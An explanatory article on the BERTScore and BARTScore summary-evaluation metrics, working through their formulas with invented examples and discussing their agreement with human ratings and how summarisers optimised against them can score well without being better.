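# BERTScore, BARTScore and the risk of optimising summaries for the model that scores them

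## What automatic summary scores measure, and why language models were brought in

BERTScore and BARTScore are automatic metrics for machine-written text. Given a summary, they return a number meant to represent its quality. Both use a pretrained language model, a neural network that has learned the statistical patterns of a language from a large body of text. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) uses the model BERT to compare the words of a machine-written sentence with those of a human-written one. *BARTScore* (Yuan, Neubig and Liu, 2021) uses the model BART to calculate how probable one text is, given another. Researchers use such scores to rank summarisers (programs that write summaries), and sometimes to select high-scoring summaries or train summarisers to produce them. However, a score can rise either because the summary is better or only because it fits the language model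 inside the metric more closely.

Human readers remain the standard for judging summaries, but they are slow, and too expensive for a team that changes its summariser every week to hire each time. In *ROUGE* (2004), Lin wrote that even a simple manual evaluation on the scale of the 2003 Document Understanding Conference would take over 3,000 hours. For *SummEval* (2020), Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues had three experts and five crowd workers rate each of 1,600 summaries, 100 from each of 16 systems. *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023) reports that scoring the same 1,600 summaries with ChatGPT costs about $3.20, and estimates that human evaluation costs 10 to 20 times as much. That estimate looks low, because even the upper figure, $64, would pay for only about twelve seconds of one reader's time per summary at the $12 an hour that SummEval's crowd workers earned on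 average.

### Source, candidate and reference

The source is the document to summarise, the candidate is the machine's summary, and the reference is a summary that a person wrote. An invented example has one source, one reference and two candidates:

- Source: Norby town council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Road bridge for six weeks from 3 June. Engineers will replace its rusted supports. Shopkeepers had asked for the work to wait until autumn.
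- Reference: The council will close Mill Road bridge for six weeks for repairs.
- Candidate A: Mill Road bridge will shut for six weeks while engineers fix it.
- Candidate B: The council will close Mill Road bridge for six months for repairs.

Candidate A is a fair summary in different words. Candidate B is nearly a copy of the reference, with one false word.

ROUGE, the long-standing default metric for summaries, counts shared word sequences. Lin defined ROUGE-N as the number of n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that the candidate shares with the reference, divided by the number of n-grams in the reference. Candidate B, the false summary, scores much higher than candidate A on both single words and word pairs. With single words, A matches 7 of the reference's 12 (0.58) and B matches 11 (0.92). With pairs, A matches 4 of 11 (0.36) and B matches 9 (0.82).

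A variant called ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, even if other words come between them. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". The candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same ROUGE-2 score because each shares only the word pair "the gunman" with the reference, but ROUGE-L gives them 0.75 and 0.5. A counting method can therefore account for word order, but it cannot match synonyms.

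Zhang and colleagues used the reference sentence "people like foreign cars" to argue against scoring by counting matching words. Two older metrics, BLEU and METEOR, score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the second has the right meaning. ROUGE-1 also scores the wrong sentence higher, because that sentence shares two of the reference's four words and the paraphrase shares only one.

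### What a language model adds

BERT is a neural network trained to predict hidden words in ordinary sentences. To do this, it turns each word piece (a word or a fragment of one) into a vector, which is a list of numbers. These vectors are called contextual embeddings because each one depends on the rest of the sentence. "Close" has one vector in "close the bridge" and another in "close to the bridge", whereas older word embeddings gave it the same vector in every sentence.

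Word pieces that are used similarly in similar sentences tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. BERTScore calculates its score by matching each word piece to the one with the nearest vector in the other text. "Shut" in candidate A can therefore earn credit against "close" in the reference, where ROUGE gives none. However, words with different meanings can also have similar vectors. "Weeks" and "months" appear in similar sentences, so their vectors are probably close together.

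BART is a generator: it takes in one text and produces another, one token (again a word or fragment) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole text y given an input x is the product of those steps:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(yₘ | y₁ … yₘ₋₁, x)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "Mill" a probability of 0.5 as the first word, then "Road" 0.9 and "bridge" 0.8. The three words together have a probability of 0.36. Products of many such fractions become tiny, so in practice one adds their logarithms instead. Here, −0.69, −0.11 and −0.22 add up to −1.02. This sum is the log-probability, and the closer it is to zero, the more expected the text. BARTScore applies this calculation to a finished summary that some other system wrote. Yuan and colleagues assume that a good summary is one that a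 generator could easily have produced from the source or the reference.

The premise is plausible, but it ties quality to the probabilities that one model assigns. If BART gave "close" a probability of 0.4 at some point and "shut" 0.05, choosing "shut" would lower the log-probability by about 2, though no reader would think the summary worse.

### With a reference or without one

ROUGE and BERTScore, in their usual form, are reference-based metrics, which grade a candidate summary against a human-written one. A reference-free metric grades the candidate using only the source. BARTScore can work either way, depending on which text the generator receives as input. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) gives the main reasons for doing without references: they are expensive, a task may need several because there are many good ways to put the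 same information, and a poor reference makes the grade unreliable. The survey also covers a later reference-free method, "LLM-as-a-judge", in which a large language model is given written instructions and generates its rating as text.

Poor references are common enough to matter. When Fabbri and colleagues included the human-written references among the machine summaries, their experts gave them 3.26 out of 5 for coherence. Summaries that copied the first three sentences of the article got 4.16, and BART's got 4.18. Closeness to a reference of that quality is a doubtful goal. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2023), in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, call similarity to references a red herring because it can reward surface likeness at the expense of meaning.

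Then there is the matter of what "quality" covers. At least four things go into it:

- Coverage: the summary includes the important content. SummEval's nearest rating, "relevance", also marks a summary down for including anything else.
- Faithfulness: it states only what the source supports. SummEval's name for this is "consistency".
- Fluency: each sentence is grammatical and clean.
- Coherence: the sentences build on one another and do not just sit in a heap.

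A summary can have some of these qualities without the others. Candidate B is fluent and coherent but unfaithful. In SummEval's expert ratings, a version of GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI, scored 3.63 for coherence and 3.40 for consistency, while a system named Fast-abs-rl scored 2.38 and 4.67. Their averages across all four ratings are 3.6 and 3.8, which hides how differently they fail. Gehrmann and colleagues report an analysis of the 2004 Document Understanding Conference that found almost no correlation between ratings of language quality and coverage.

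### Two news datasets

Most of the evidence on these metrics comes from two collections of English news. One, CNN/DailyMail, pairs articles from the two outlets with human-written bullet-point summaries. It began as a question-answering dataset, and its reference summaries have flaws that reflect this origin. Fabbri and colleagues found some that contained links and teasers for other articles, and many that were just bullet points run together.

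Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, built XSum from 226,711 BBC articles. Each article opens with a one-sentence introduction, usually written by the article's author. XSum uses that sentence as the reference summary and the remaining text as the source, so the source may not support every detail of the reference. The figures below come from the same paper, which treats CNN and DailyMail separately.

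| | CNN | DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average article length, words | 761 | 653 | 431 |
| Average reference length, words | 46 | 55 | 23 |
| Single words in the reference that are not in the article | 17% | 17% | 36% |
| Word pairs in the reference that are not in the article | 54% | 54% | 83% |
| ROUGE-1 (out of 100) for copying the article's opening | 29.2 | 40.7 | 16.3 |

Copying works fairly well on CNN/DailyMail and badly on XSum, where the summariser has to rephrase. A metric may therefore do well on CNN/DailyMail partly because of the copying. Human ratings of XSum summaries are also scarcer. *Finding a Balanced Degree of Automation for Summary Evaluation* (2021) used three existing sets of human scores, none of them from XSum, and had to collect new scores for 100 XSum articles.

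### Agreement with human ratings

Researchers test a metric by correlating its scores with human ratings of the same summaries. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the two sets of numbers follow a straight line, and Spearman's measures how consistently one rises with the other. Kendall's tau is the share of system pairs that the metric and the humans put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders, with a correction for ties. Tau is 1 when the two orderings fully agree and about 0 when they are unrelated. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.5 means that the metric and the humans agree on the order of three pairs in four.

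The correlation can describe whole summarisers or single summaries, and *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) gives formulas for both. The system-level correlation compares each summariser's average metric score over all documents with its average human rating. The summary-level correlation is calculated between the metric's scores and the human ratings for different summaries of the same document, then averaged over documents. A metric may have a high system-level correlation but a low summary-level one. If its scores for single summaries are too high about as often as they are too low, averaging over 100 documents cancels most of the error, but the error remains when someone uses the metric to choose between two summaries of one article.

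ROUGE did well on this test at first. On short single-document summaries from the 2002 Document Understanding Conference, Lin found a system-level Pearson correlation of 0.99 for ROUGE-2, though the correlation was 0.84 on the 2001 data and mostly lower for summaries of several documents. Later systems were harder to tell apart. In SummEval, the system-level tau for ROUGE-2 was 0.16 for coherence, 0.29 for relevance, 0.48 for fluency and 0.59 for consistency. Even the consistency figure overstates how well ROUGE-2 measures consistency. The systems in that comparison copied heavily, and copied text is seldom false, so a statistic that measures only the length of copied stretches, without using a reference, reached 0.65.

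There are three more reasons to treat such correlations as rough. First, they are imprecise. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) cites a 95% confidence interval for ROUGE-2 on SummEval that runs from −0.09 to 0.84. Second, the same paper shows that easy comparisons, between systems with widely separated scores, inflate the correlations. New systems on CNN/DailyMail typically claimed a gain of about 0.5 ROUGE-1 points, but ROUGE-1 had almost no correlation with human rankings for pairs of systems less than 0.5 points apart. Third, the ranking of metrics depends on the correlation formula. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024) counts twelve correlation measures, from four ways of grouping the scores and three coefficients, and finds that any two rank the metrics differently.

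Human ratings are not fully reliable either. In SummEval, the correlation between crowd workers' and experts' ratings was near zero, and the experts agreed well with one another only after a second round in which they could see each other's scores.

### Measure and target

A correlation study uses the score as a measure, grading summaries after they are written. The score becomes a target once it helps decide which summaries the system outputs. A program may generate several candidates and keep the one with the highest score, or training may adjust the summariser to raise its scores. Ito and colleagues list both uses for reference-free metrics, which suit these uses because no human summary exists when the system generates its own.

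Searching for summaries with high scores turns up good ones, but also ones that the metric overrates. The overrated ones may be rare among ordinary outputs, so a metric's correlation with human ratings on those outputs is a poor guide to how often they will appear once summaries are selected by score.

Gaming a metric means raising the score through a flaw in the metric rather than through better summaries, whether or not anyone intends it. ROUGE-N as Lin defined it never penalises length, so a program could return the whole Norby article as its "summary" and match 11 of the reference's 12 words, as many as candidate B and four more than candidate A. Later practice mostly fixed this by using a version that also measures how much of the candidate matches the reference. This lowers the copied article's score to 0.48, below candidate A's 0.58.

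Overoptimisation means continuing to raise a score after the quality it stands for has stopped improving or started to fall. Score and quality may well improve together at first, so the turning point is hard to notice for anyone watching only the score.

SummEval gives a hint of what this might look like. Fast-abs-rl, the faithful but incoherent system, had ROUGE-L as part of its training reward. It scored higher than the copied first three sentences on ROUGE-L (0.381 to 0.361) but lower on coherence (2.38 to 4.16). This is weak evidence, because SummEval was not a controlled test of training on a metric. Bottom-Up, whose description in SummEval mentions no such reward, had similar scores (0.382 and 2.73), while ROUGESal, which trained on ROUGE along with two other rewards, scored 3.44 for coherence.

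## How BERTScore compares a summary with a reference

BERTScore compares a candidate summary with a reference one token at a time. Once the language model has produced a vector for each token, the rest of the calculation is short enough to do by hand. A small example shows how a false summary can get a high score.

### From two texts to one number

BERTScore first splits the summary and the reference into tokens, keeping common words whole and breaking unfamiliar ones into fragments. A language model then produces a contextual embedding for every token in each text.

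The program next compares every reference token with every candidate token by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. BERTScore scales all vectors to length 1 beforehand, so the cosine equals the inner product, which it computes by multiplying the two lists of numbers position by position and adding the results.

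Each reference token keeps only its highest similarity to any candidate token. The average of these values is the recall. Precision is the same average taken over the candidate's tokens, each with its highest similarity to any reference token. If the reference has k tokens with vectors x₁ … xₖ, and the candidate has m tokens with vectors y₁ … yₘ, then:

Recall: R = (1/k) × Σᵢ maxⱼ (xᵢ · yⱼ)

Precision: P = (1/m) × Σⱼ maxᵢ (xᵢ · yⱼ)

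F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

F1 combines precision and recall and lies closer to the lower of the two. Zhang and colleagues recommend it for general use. They call the matching greedy because it pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text, even if that token is already paired with another. If there are several references, the program scores the candidate against each and keeps the highest score.

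Take an invented example in which the reference is "profits fell sharply" and the candidate is "profits rose". Suppose that the model gives these similarities:

| Reference token | Similarity to "profits" | Similarity to "rose" | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| profits | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| fell | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| sharply | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

"Profits" scores 0.95 against itself rather than 1 because the surrounding words differ in the two texts. Recall is the average of the last column, (0.95 + 0.85 + 0.60) / 3 = 0.80. Precision is the average of the candidate's scores, 0.95 for "profits" and 0.85 for "rose", which is 0.90. F1 is 0.85, even though the candidate states the opposite of the reference.

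Recall falls short of 1 mainly because the candidate has no good match for "sharply". That missing adverb accounts for two thirds of the shortfall, and reversing "fell" to "rose" accounts for a quarter. If the candidate were instead "profits dropped", and "dropped" had a similarity of 0.90 to "fell" with the other numbers unchanged, F1 would rise only to 0.87. The true summary would then score 0.02 higher than the false one.

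A summary loses recall when it leaves out part of the reference, and loses precision when it adds something the reference lacks. When Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on shortened sentences, recall matched human ratings of meaning more closely, while precision more closely matched ratings of grammar.

### Why opposites have similar vectors

The 0.85 similarity between "fell" and "rose" is invented, but a high value is plausible because words that occur in similar sentences tend to have similar vectors. Either verb fits in "profits ___ sharply last year". *Intuitive Contrasting Map for Antonym Embeddings* (2020) gives "fast" and "slow" as an example of opposites with similar vectors in older word embeddings.

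Contextual embeddings could in principle do better, since a whole sentence often shows the direction of a change. For example, "rose" fits "profits ___ after a record year for sales" better than "fell" does. But *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), a paper about building a large graph of Turkish synonyms, cites later work in which the problem persists in transformer models, the family that includes BERT. It adds that members of the same category, such as "cat" and "dog", can also look as similar as synonyms. Days of the week are another such category.

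The difference between synonyms and antonyms seems to be present in a model's vectors but mostly lost when two vectors are reduced to a single cosine similarity. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) measured cosine similarities between synonyms, antonyms and random words at several depths of language models, and found them a poor guide to how the words were related. Probes, which are small classifiers trained to pick out one property from a model's internal activations, could recover the difference. The 2020 paper found much the same for the older embeddings, where a further mapping trained on a small labelled sample could tell synonyms from antonyms. The 2026 similarity test used word pairs without the prompts that gave the probes some context, so it is only indirect evidence about tokens inside a full summary.

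There is more direct evidence from BERTScore itself. Zhang and colleagues ranked 560 German-to-English translations by similarity to their references, once by human ratings and once by BERTScore, with rank 1 the most similar. They then looked for large disagreements, including these:

| What the translation had, and what the reference had | Human rank | BERTScore rank |
|---|---|---|
| "Tuesday" for "Monday" | 413 | 135 |
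| "English" for "the German language" | 558 | 131 |
| "1,80 metres" for "5ft 11in" | 124 | 551 |

In the first two rows, a false detail lowers the score only slightly. In the third, a correct conversion of units ranks near the bottom, though the clumsy English around it ("in size") may have contributed. The authors chose these cases because the errors were large, so the table shows that such errors happen but not how often.

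BERTScore can also miss large differences between numbers. *FinNuE* (2025) compared pairs of financial sentences containing percentages. BERTScore gave 0.9639 to a pair that differed by 0.44 percentage points and a higher score, 0.9764, to a pair that differed by 36. The formula treats a number like any other token and doesn't measure numerical distance.

### Weighting by rarity

In the basic formula every token counts equally, so "the" has as much influence as "bridge". Zhang and colleagues offer an optional correction called inverse document frequency (idf), which gives rare tokens more weight. If a token w appears in n of the M references in the test set, then:

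idf(w) = −log(n / M)

A token that appears in every reference gets a weight of zero. BERTScore multiplies each token's highest similarity by the token's weight, then divides the total by the sum of the weights. It also adds one to the counts so that a token absent from all the references still has a usable weight.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that "profits" appears in 200 of 1,000 references, "fell" in 100 and "sharply" in 10. With natural logarithms, the weights are 1.61, 2.30 and 4.61. Recall for "profits rose" drops from 0.80 to 0.73. Some drop is reasonable because the candidate omits "sharply", but the drop comes from that rare adverb and not from the reversed verb. Rarity is only a rough measure of importance. "Not" is common, so idf gives it a low weight, although it can reverse the meaning of a whole sentence.

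In the translation tests in *BERTScore: Evaluating Text Generation with BERT*, idf weighting sometimes helped a little and sometimes not at all. It helped more with image captions. Most of the paper's experiments leave it off, and according to the software's PyPI page, *bert score*, the weights become unreliable when there are few references. The weights also depend on the test set, so the same candidate and reference can receive different idf-weighted scores in different studies.

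### Rescaling the numbers

Cosine similarity can run from −1 to 1, but BERTScores occupy a much narrower band near the top. To spread them out, Zhang and colleagues measured what the metric gives to texts that have nothing to do with each other. For each language and model, they paired sentences at random from Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, until they had one million pairs, and averaged the scores. This average is the baseline b, and the rescaled score is:

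rescaled score = (score − b) / (1 − b)

An average random pair now gets 0, and a perfect match still gets 1. With an invented baseline of 0.60, the F1 of "profits rose" becomes (0.847 − 0.60) / 0.40 = 0.62.

Real baselines can be higher. In an example on the software page, the same files scored with RoBERTa-large, a larger relative of BERT, get a raw F1 of 0.959 and a rescaled F1 of 0.759, so the baseline must be about 0.83. This means two unrelated English sentences score about 0.83 on average with that model, and a raw score of 0.85 is close to chance.

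Rescaling subtracts one constant from every score and divides by another. This makes the numbers easier to read without changing the order of the candidates or the correlations with human ratings. "Profits dropped" moves from 0.87 to 0.67 and stays just ahead of "profits rose". The gap between them grows from 0.02 to 0.05 only because the units have changed. With a baseline of 0.83, rescaling multiplies every gap by about six, so a reported improvement of 0.06 may be 0.01 on the raw scale.

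### Choosing a model, a layer and a length

BERT and its relatives are stacks of layers, and each layer produces a new vector for every token. BERTScore normally uses the vectors from one layer. To choose it, Zhang and colleagues used WMT16, a 2016 collection of human-rated machine translations, with 560 translations into English from each of six languages. They calculated F1 using different layers and chose the layer whose scores correlated best with the human ratings.

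The middle layers generally worked better than the last ones. The chosen layer was the 9th of 12 for BERT-base, the 17th of 24 for RoBERTa-large, and the 7th of 24 for XLNet-large. These choices reflect how people rated single translated sentences. They may also work for summaries of several sentences, but the tuning gives no direct evidence that they do.

The choice of model is also unsettled. The main text of the BERTScore paper recommends RoBERTa-large for English, but an appendix recommends a version trained further on MNLI, a dataset for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. That training might help with reversals, since it teaches the model to recognise contradiction. The software page lists a newer model, DeBERTa-xlarge, also trained on MNLI, as the one that agrees best with human ratings. RoBERTa-large is still the default for English,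 so anyone who runs the package without changing its settings gets a model that the package's developers no longer consider the best.

BERT and RoBERTa accept at most 512 tokens, two of which mark the start and end of the text. BERTScore's PyPI page therefore describes the score as undefined beyond 510 tokens, and the software cuts off the rest. Another implementation, documented in Lightning AI's *BERT Score*, lets the user set the maximum length and also trims longer texts. The short news summaries in CNN/DailyMail and XSum fit easily, but a long report summary may not. The average CNN article would also be too long if someone compared a candidate summary with the source instead of a reference.

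Using a different model can relax the length limit. *CiteFix* (2025), which matches statements to the documents that might support them, uses embeddings from Longformer, a model built for long texts. However, the resulting scores are not on the same scale as scores computed with other models.

### Why scores from different settings are not comparable

The meaning of a raw BERTScore depends on the model and language used. Zhang and colleagues scored translations into German with a multilingual version of BERT, and their raw and rescaled scores imply a baseline of about 0.61 for unrelated sentences. A score of 0.80 is then roughly halfway between an unrelated pair and a perfect match. With RoBERTa-large on English, 0.80 is below the average for unrelated sentences.

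Rescaling removes only part of the difference between models. It sets the random average to 0 and a perfect match to 1, but two models can still give the same ordinary summary different scores. One model may place "rose" very near "fell" while another places them further apart, and subtracting a constant doesn't remove that difference.

In practice, scores called BERTScore are computed with quite different settings. The original BERTScore software defaults to RoBERTa-large without rescaling. The documentation page *gec_metrics.metrics.bertscore module* shows that the gec-metrics library defaults to the smaller BERT-base with rescaling. *Towards Safer Social Media Platforms* (2025) reports using recall alone, with DeBERTa-large and no idf, to find labelled examples similar to a given post. CiteFix also averages in one direction only. Each choice may suit its purpose, but comparing scores computed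 with different settings doesn't show which texts are better.

Even smaller changes can affect the scores. According to the software page, a faster tokeniser gives different scores, and a new version of the library that supplies the models may do so too. The package therefore prints a short code with each result, recording the model, layer, idf setting and software versions, and the authors ask researchers to publish it. Scores from two papers can be compared if they have the same code and test set. Without the code, it is safest to score all the summaries with one configuration.

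### Greedy matching and MoverScore

Greedy matching has an obvious alternative, which is to limit how much any one token can be used. Zhao, Peyrard and colleagues (2019), in *MoverScore*, developed a metric along these lines at about the same time as BERTScore. MoverScore also compares contextual embeddings, but treats the comparison as a transport problem. Every word has a weight, and the weights in each text add up to 1. The program looks for the cheapest way to move all the weight from the words of one text to the words of the other:

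minimise Σᵢⱼ Fᵢⱼ × d(xᵢ, yⱼ)

Here d is the straight-line distance between two vectors and Fᵢⱼ is the amount of weight that moves between word i and word j. The amounts leaving each word in one text, or arriving at each word in the other, must add up to that word's weight. MoverScore takes the weights from idf and can use word pairs as well as single words.

The profits example shows what the constraint does. Give the three reference words a weight of one third each, and the two candidate words one half each. "Profits" matches "profits" and "fell" matches "rose", as before. In BERTScore, "sharply" also took "rose". Now "rose" has only a sixth left to give, and "sharply" has to take the other sixth from "profits", at a similarity of 0.45. Averaging the similarities over this arrangement gives 0.775 instead of the recall of 0.80. (MoverScore itself would report a result based on distances,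 but the arrangement is the same.)

The constraint lowers the credit for a word with no real counterpart. It doesn't affect the score for the reversal, because "fell" is still the best available match for "rose".

Zhao and colleagues call BERTScore's alignments "hard" and one-to-one, and their own "soft". "One-to-one" is a little misleading, because although each token sends all its weight to one counterpart, several tokens can match the same counterpart, as "fell" and "sharply" both did. Zhao and colleagues show that BERTScore's precision and recall are each a special case of their transport formula, without the optimisation.

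The more careful matching mattered little in translation tests. Zhao and colleagues themselves found it only marginally better than greedy matching. Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods using the same 12-layer BERT model without further refinements, and greedy F1 correlated better with human ratings than single-word transport did for all seven language pairs. MoverScore also changes the vectors. It uses a BERT model trained further on MNLI, and combines the last five layers by taking the average, minimum and maximum at each position. These two changes helped MoverScore, and they also helped BERTScore when Zhang and colleagues added them. The quality of the embeddings seems to limit both metrics more than the way they pair words.

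### What the matching leaves out

BERTScore may not penalise repetition, because several tokens in the candidate can match the same token in the reference. BLEU, the older translation metric, lets each n-gram in the reference match at most once, so a candidate that contains "the council" three times gets credit for it once if the reference contains it once. In BERTScore, all three copies can match the same words in the reference and raise precision. The copies would have somewhat different vectors because their neighbouring words differ, so they would not all get full credit, but the formula has no rule against crediting repeats.

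The formula also has no step that checks who did what to whom. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" contain exactly the same words, so only the contextual embeddings can register the difference, which they do to some extent. Zhang and colleagues tested the metric on PAWS, a dataset in which swapping words often changes a sentence's meaning, and measured how often a true paraphrase scored higher than a false one. Guessing would achieve 50%. BERTScore's F1 reached 68.5%, against 53.6% for ROUGE-L, while on ordinary question pairs it reached 76.1%. BERTScore therefore does better than counting words, but on PAWS it still scores the false paraphrase higher nearly a third of the time.

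BERTScore can match a token in the candidate's first sentence with one in the reference's last sentence. Its formula has no term for the order of the sentences or for whether each follows from the one before, so coherence can affect the score only by changing the embeddings.

Finally, a comparison with the reference alone cannot separate a correct addition from a false one. The Norby reference does not include the date the bridge will close. If one candidate correctly adds "from 3 June" and another wrongly adds "from 3 July", both will lose about the same amount of precision, because neither date has a counterpart in the reference.

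## How BARTScore scores a summary by its probability

BARTScore grades a summary by how likely BART would be to generate it from another text, rather than by matching words. That text can be the source, so BARTScore may be able to distinguish the true closing date from the false one even when the reference gives no date.

Yuan and colleagues argue that metrics like BERTScore leave useful parts of the model unused. BERTScore takes vectors from inside the network and ignores the output layer, which turns them into predictions. BARTScore uses all of BART for a task close to its original training task, producing text, and needs no human ratings for training.

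### From token probabilities to a score

BART is a sequence-to-sequence model, in which an encoder reads the input text and a decoder produces the output. To grade a summary, the program feeds the decoder the candidate's own tokens and records, at each position, the probability that BART gave to the token that really does come next. If the input text is x and the scored text y has m tokens, the general formula is:

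BARTScore = Σₜ wₜ × log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

Here wₜ is a weight for the token at position t. Yuan and colleagues tried ignoring very common words, weighting by idf, and weighting each token by its prior probability. None of these worked better than equal weights, so they gave every token the same weight, whether it is part of a date or a comma.

Equal weights still leave a choice between adding the log-probabilities and averaging them. A sum falls with every extra token, because no logarithm of a probability is above zero, and so it favours short texts. In practice the score is an average, which is how Lu, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis*, write it:

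BARTScore = (1/m) × Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

Some evidence for this choice comes from translation. *Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation in Many Languages via Zero-Shot Paraphrasing* (Thompson and Post, 2020) compared the sum and the average for Prism, an earlier metric of the same kind, and found that the average agreed slightly better with human ratings.

In an invented example, a candidate contains the phrase "from 3 June" followed by a full stop. Given the source, BART assigns these four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.5. Their logarithms are −0.69, −0.92, −0.22 and −0.69, and the average is −0.63. If the candidate wrongly has "9" instead of "3", and BART gives "9" a probability of 0.01, the second logarithm becomes −4.61 and the average falls to −1.55, assuming the other probabilities stay the same.

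The highest possible score is 0, and there is no lowest. A score is easier to interpret when converted to the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.53 for a score of −0.63 and 0.21 for −1.55. BARTScore has no equivalent of the baseline that rescales BERTScore, and a score of −1.5 means little unless the reader knows which model produced it and from what input.

### Four directions

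The formula needs an input text and a text to score, and Yuan and colleagues fill these two places in four ways.

**Source to candidate.** The score is the average log-probability that BART assigns to the summary's tokens, given the article. Yuan and colleagues call this direction "faithfulness", and it is the only one of the four that needs no reference. In the Norby example, the source contains "3 June", so BART should give that date a higher probability than "3 July".

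Leaving things out lowers the score very little in this direction. A candidate consisting only of "Norby town council voted on Tuesday" might well get a high score, since the article opens with nearly those words. Thompson and Post noticed that Prism also penalised a sentence less for dropping part of the input's meaning than for adding to it.

Yuan and colleagues also use the "faithfulness" direction to measure coherence and fluency, and on SummEval they compare its scores with all four human ratings. Any one version of BART therefore gives each summary a single score for all four qualities. If one summary is more coherent and another more faithful, as with GPT-2 and Fast-abs-rl, that score cannot rank the two correctly on both qualities.

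For the **reference-to-candidate** score, BART takes the human-written summary as input, and the score is the log-probability of the candidate. This is BARTScore's version of precision, and it measures how far the reference supports the candidate's content. The Norby reference supports neither "from 3 June" nor "from 3 July", so either phrase would lower the score, as it does in BERTScore.

In the **candidate-to-reference** direction, BART takes the candidate as input, and the score is the log-probability of the reference. This is the recall version, which measures whether the candidate contains enough for BART to produce the human summary. If a candidate omits the six weeks, "six" in the reference becomes hard to predict. Yuan and colleagues use this direction for REALSumm, a dataset in which human raters counted how many of the reference's pieces of information each summary covered. The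 scored tokens are the same for every candidate, so a candidate's phrasing affects the score only as input, and a clumsy list of the right facts could score well.

Yuan and colleagues average the precision and recall scores to get an F score, which they use for translation and for turning data into sentences. This is an arithmetic mean, whereas BERTScore's F1 lies closer to the lower of its precision and recall.

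A fifth arrangement, scoring the source given the candidate, might show how much of the article a summary covers without needing a reference. Thompson and Post tried this with translations and found that it added nothing useful to the source-to-output score. Yuan and colleagues do not include it, so BARTScore has no direct measure of omissions when it is used without a reference.

Scoring without a reference also depends more on the model's own ability. Prism can score a translation against a reference or against only the source, and Thompson and Post found that using the reference made it significantly better in every language pair except German to Czech. That was also the only pair in which Prism's own model translated better than the best system it was grading. They suggest that the model needs the reference mainly when it grades systems stronger than itself. One language pair is weak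 evidence, but the explanation is plausible and would also apply to BART scoring summaries.

### Four versions of the evaluator model

Plain BART is trained to restore damaged text rather than to summarise, so it may not give a high probability to a short summary of an intact article. Yuan and colleagues therefore tested three changes to the basic version.

The first is to use a BART already fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail. The dataset's references are short news summaries with run-together bullet points and occasional stray links. The model has to some extent learned this style along with how to pick out the main points, so it may give a higher score to a summary written the same way.

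This version of BART is also an ordinary summariser, so the same downloaded model can generate a summary and then score it. Yuan and colleagues present this as an advantage, because a better BART summariser could directly become a better metric.

The second change is further training on paraphrases. Yuan and colleagues trained the CNN/DailyMail version for one pass over 30,000 examples from ParaBank 2, a collection of English paraphrases made by machine translation from Czech. This took less than an hour on two graphics cards. The training is meant to make the score less sensitive to differences in wording between a candidate and a reference. It suits the source-to-candidate direction less well, because a summary is not a paraphrase of its article, and Yuan and colleagues found that it made BARTScore worse at detecting factual errors.

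The third change leaves the model as it is and adds a short phrase, or prompt, in front of the text to be scored. For the source-to-candidate direction, Yuan and colleagues started from "in summary" and used a thesaurus website to collect 70 phrases, including "in a nutshell" and the less apt "bringing up the rear". For comparisons with a reference, they started from "in other words" and collected 34. They score each summary once with every phrase and average the results. For translation, where 34 passes over a large test set would have taken a lot of computation, they used earlier data to pick a single prompt, "such as". Prompts helped most in judging coverage of content and seldom helped in judging factual correctness.

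Yuan and colleagues also tried two other sequence-to-sequence models, T5 and PEGASUS, in place of BART on translations into English, and concluded that neither was an improvement. But without further training, T5-base's scores agreed with human ratings better than BART's for six of the seven language pairs. BART was ahead on all seven only after both models had been trained on CNN/DailyMail.

### When style outweighs an error

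In the invented example, the false date lowered the score of a four-token phrase by 0.92. If the same phrase is part of a 40-token summary, the total loss is the same but is averaged over ten times as many tokens, so the score falls by only 0.09. If more conventional wording then raises the probability of every token in a summary from 0.5 to 0.6, each token's log-probability rises by 0.18, and so does the average. This gain from style is twice the loss from the false date.

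Together, the two effects can give a false summary a higher BARTScore than an accurate one. An accurate 40-token summary with a probability of 0.5 for every token scores −0.69. A more conventional summary with one false token at 0.01 and 39 others at 0.6 scores −0.61. A second false token would lower its score to −0.72, just below the accurate one.

A conditional log-probability can always be split into two parts:

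log p(y | x) = log p(y) + log [p(y | x) / p(y)]

The first part is how common the wording is regardless of the source, and the second is how much more probable the source makes it. A false date mainly lowers the second part, and only at one or two tokens, while conventional phrasing can raise the first part throughout the text. When every token has equal weight, many small gains can cancel out one serious error.

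Real sentences don't have uniform probabilities, so it is worth looking at some actual scores. Thompson and Post give Prism's results for several versions of one sentence, with "Jason went to school at the University of Madrid" as the reference:

| Version | Average log-probability |
|---|---|
| Exact copy of the reference | −0.13 |
| "Jason attended the University of Madrid" | −0.57 |
| "will go" in place of "went" | −0.99 |
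| "Berlin" in place of "Madrid" | −1.06 |
| "Jason went school at University of Madrid" | −1.43 |

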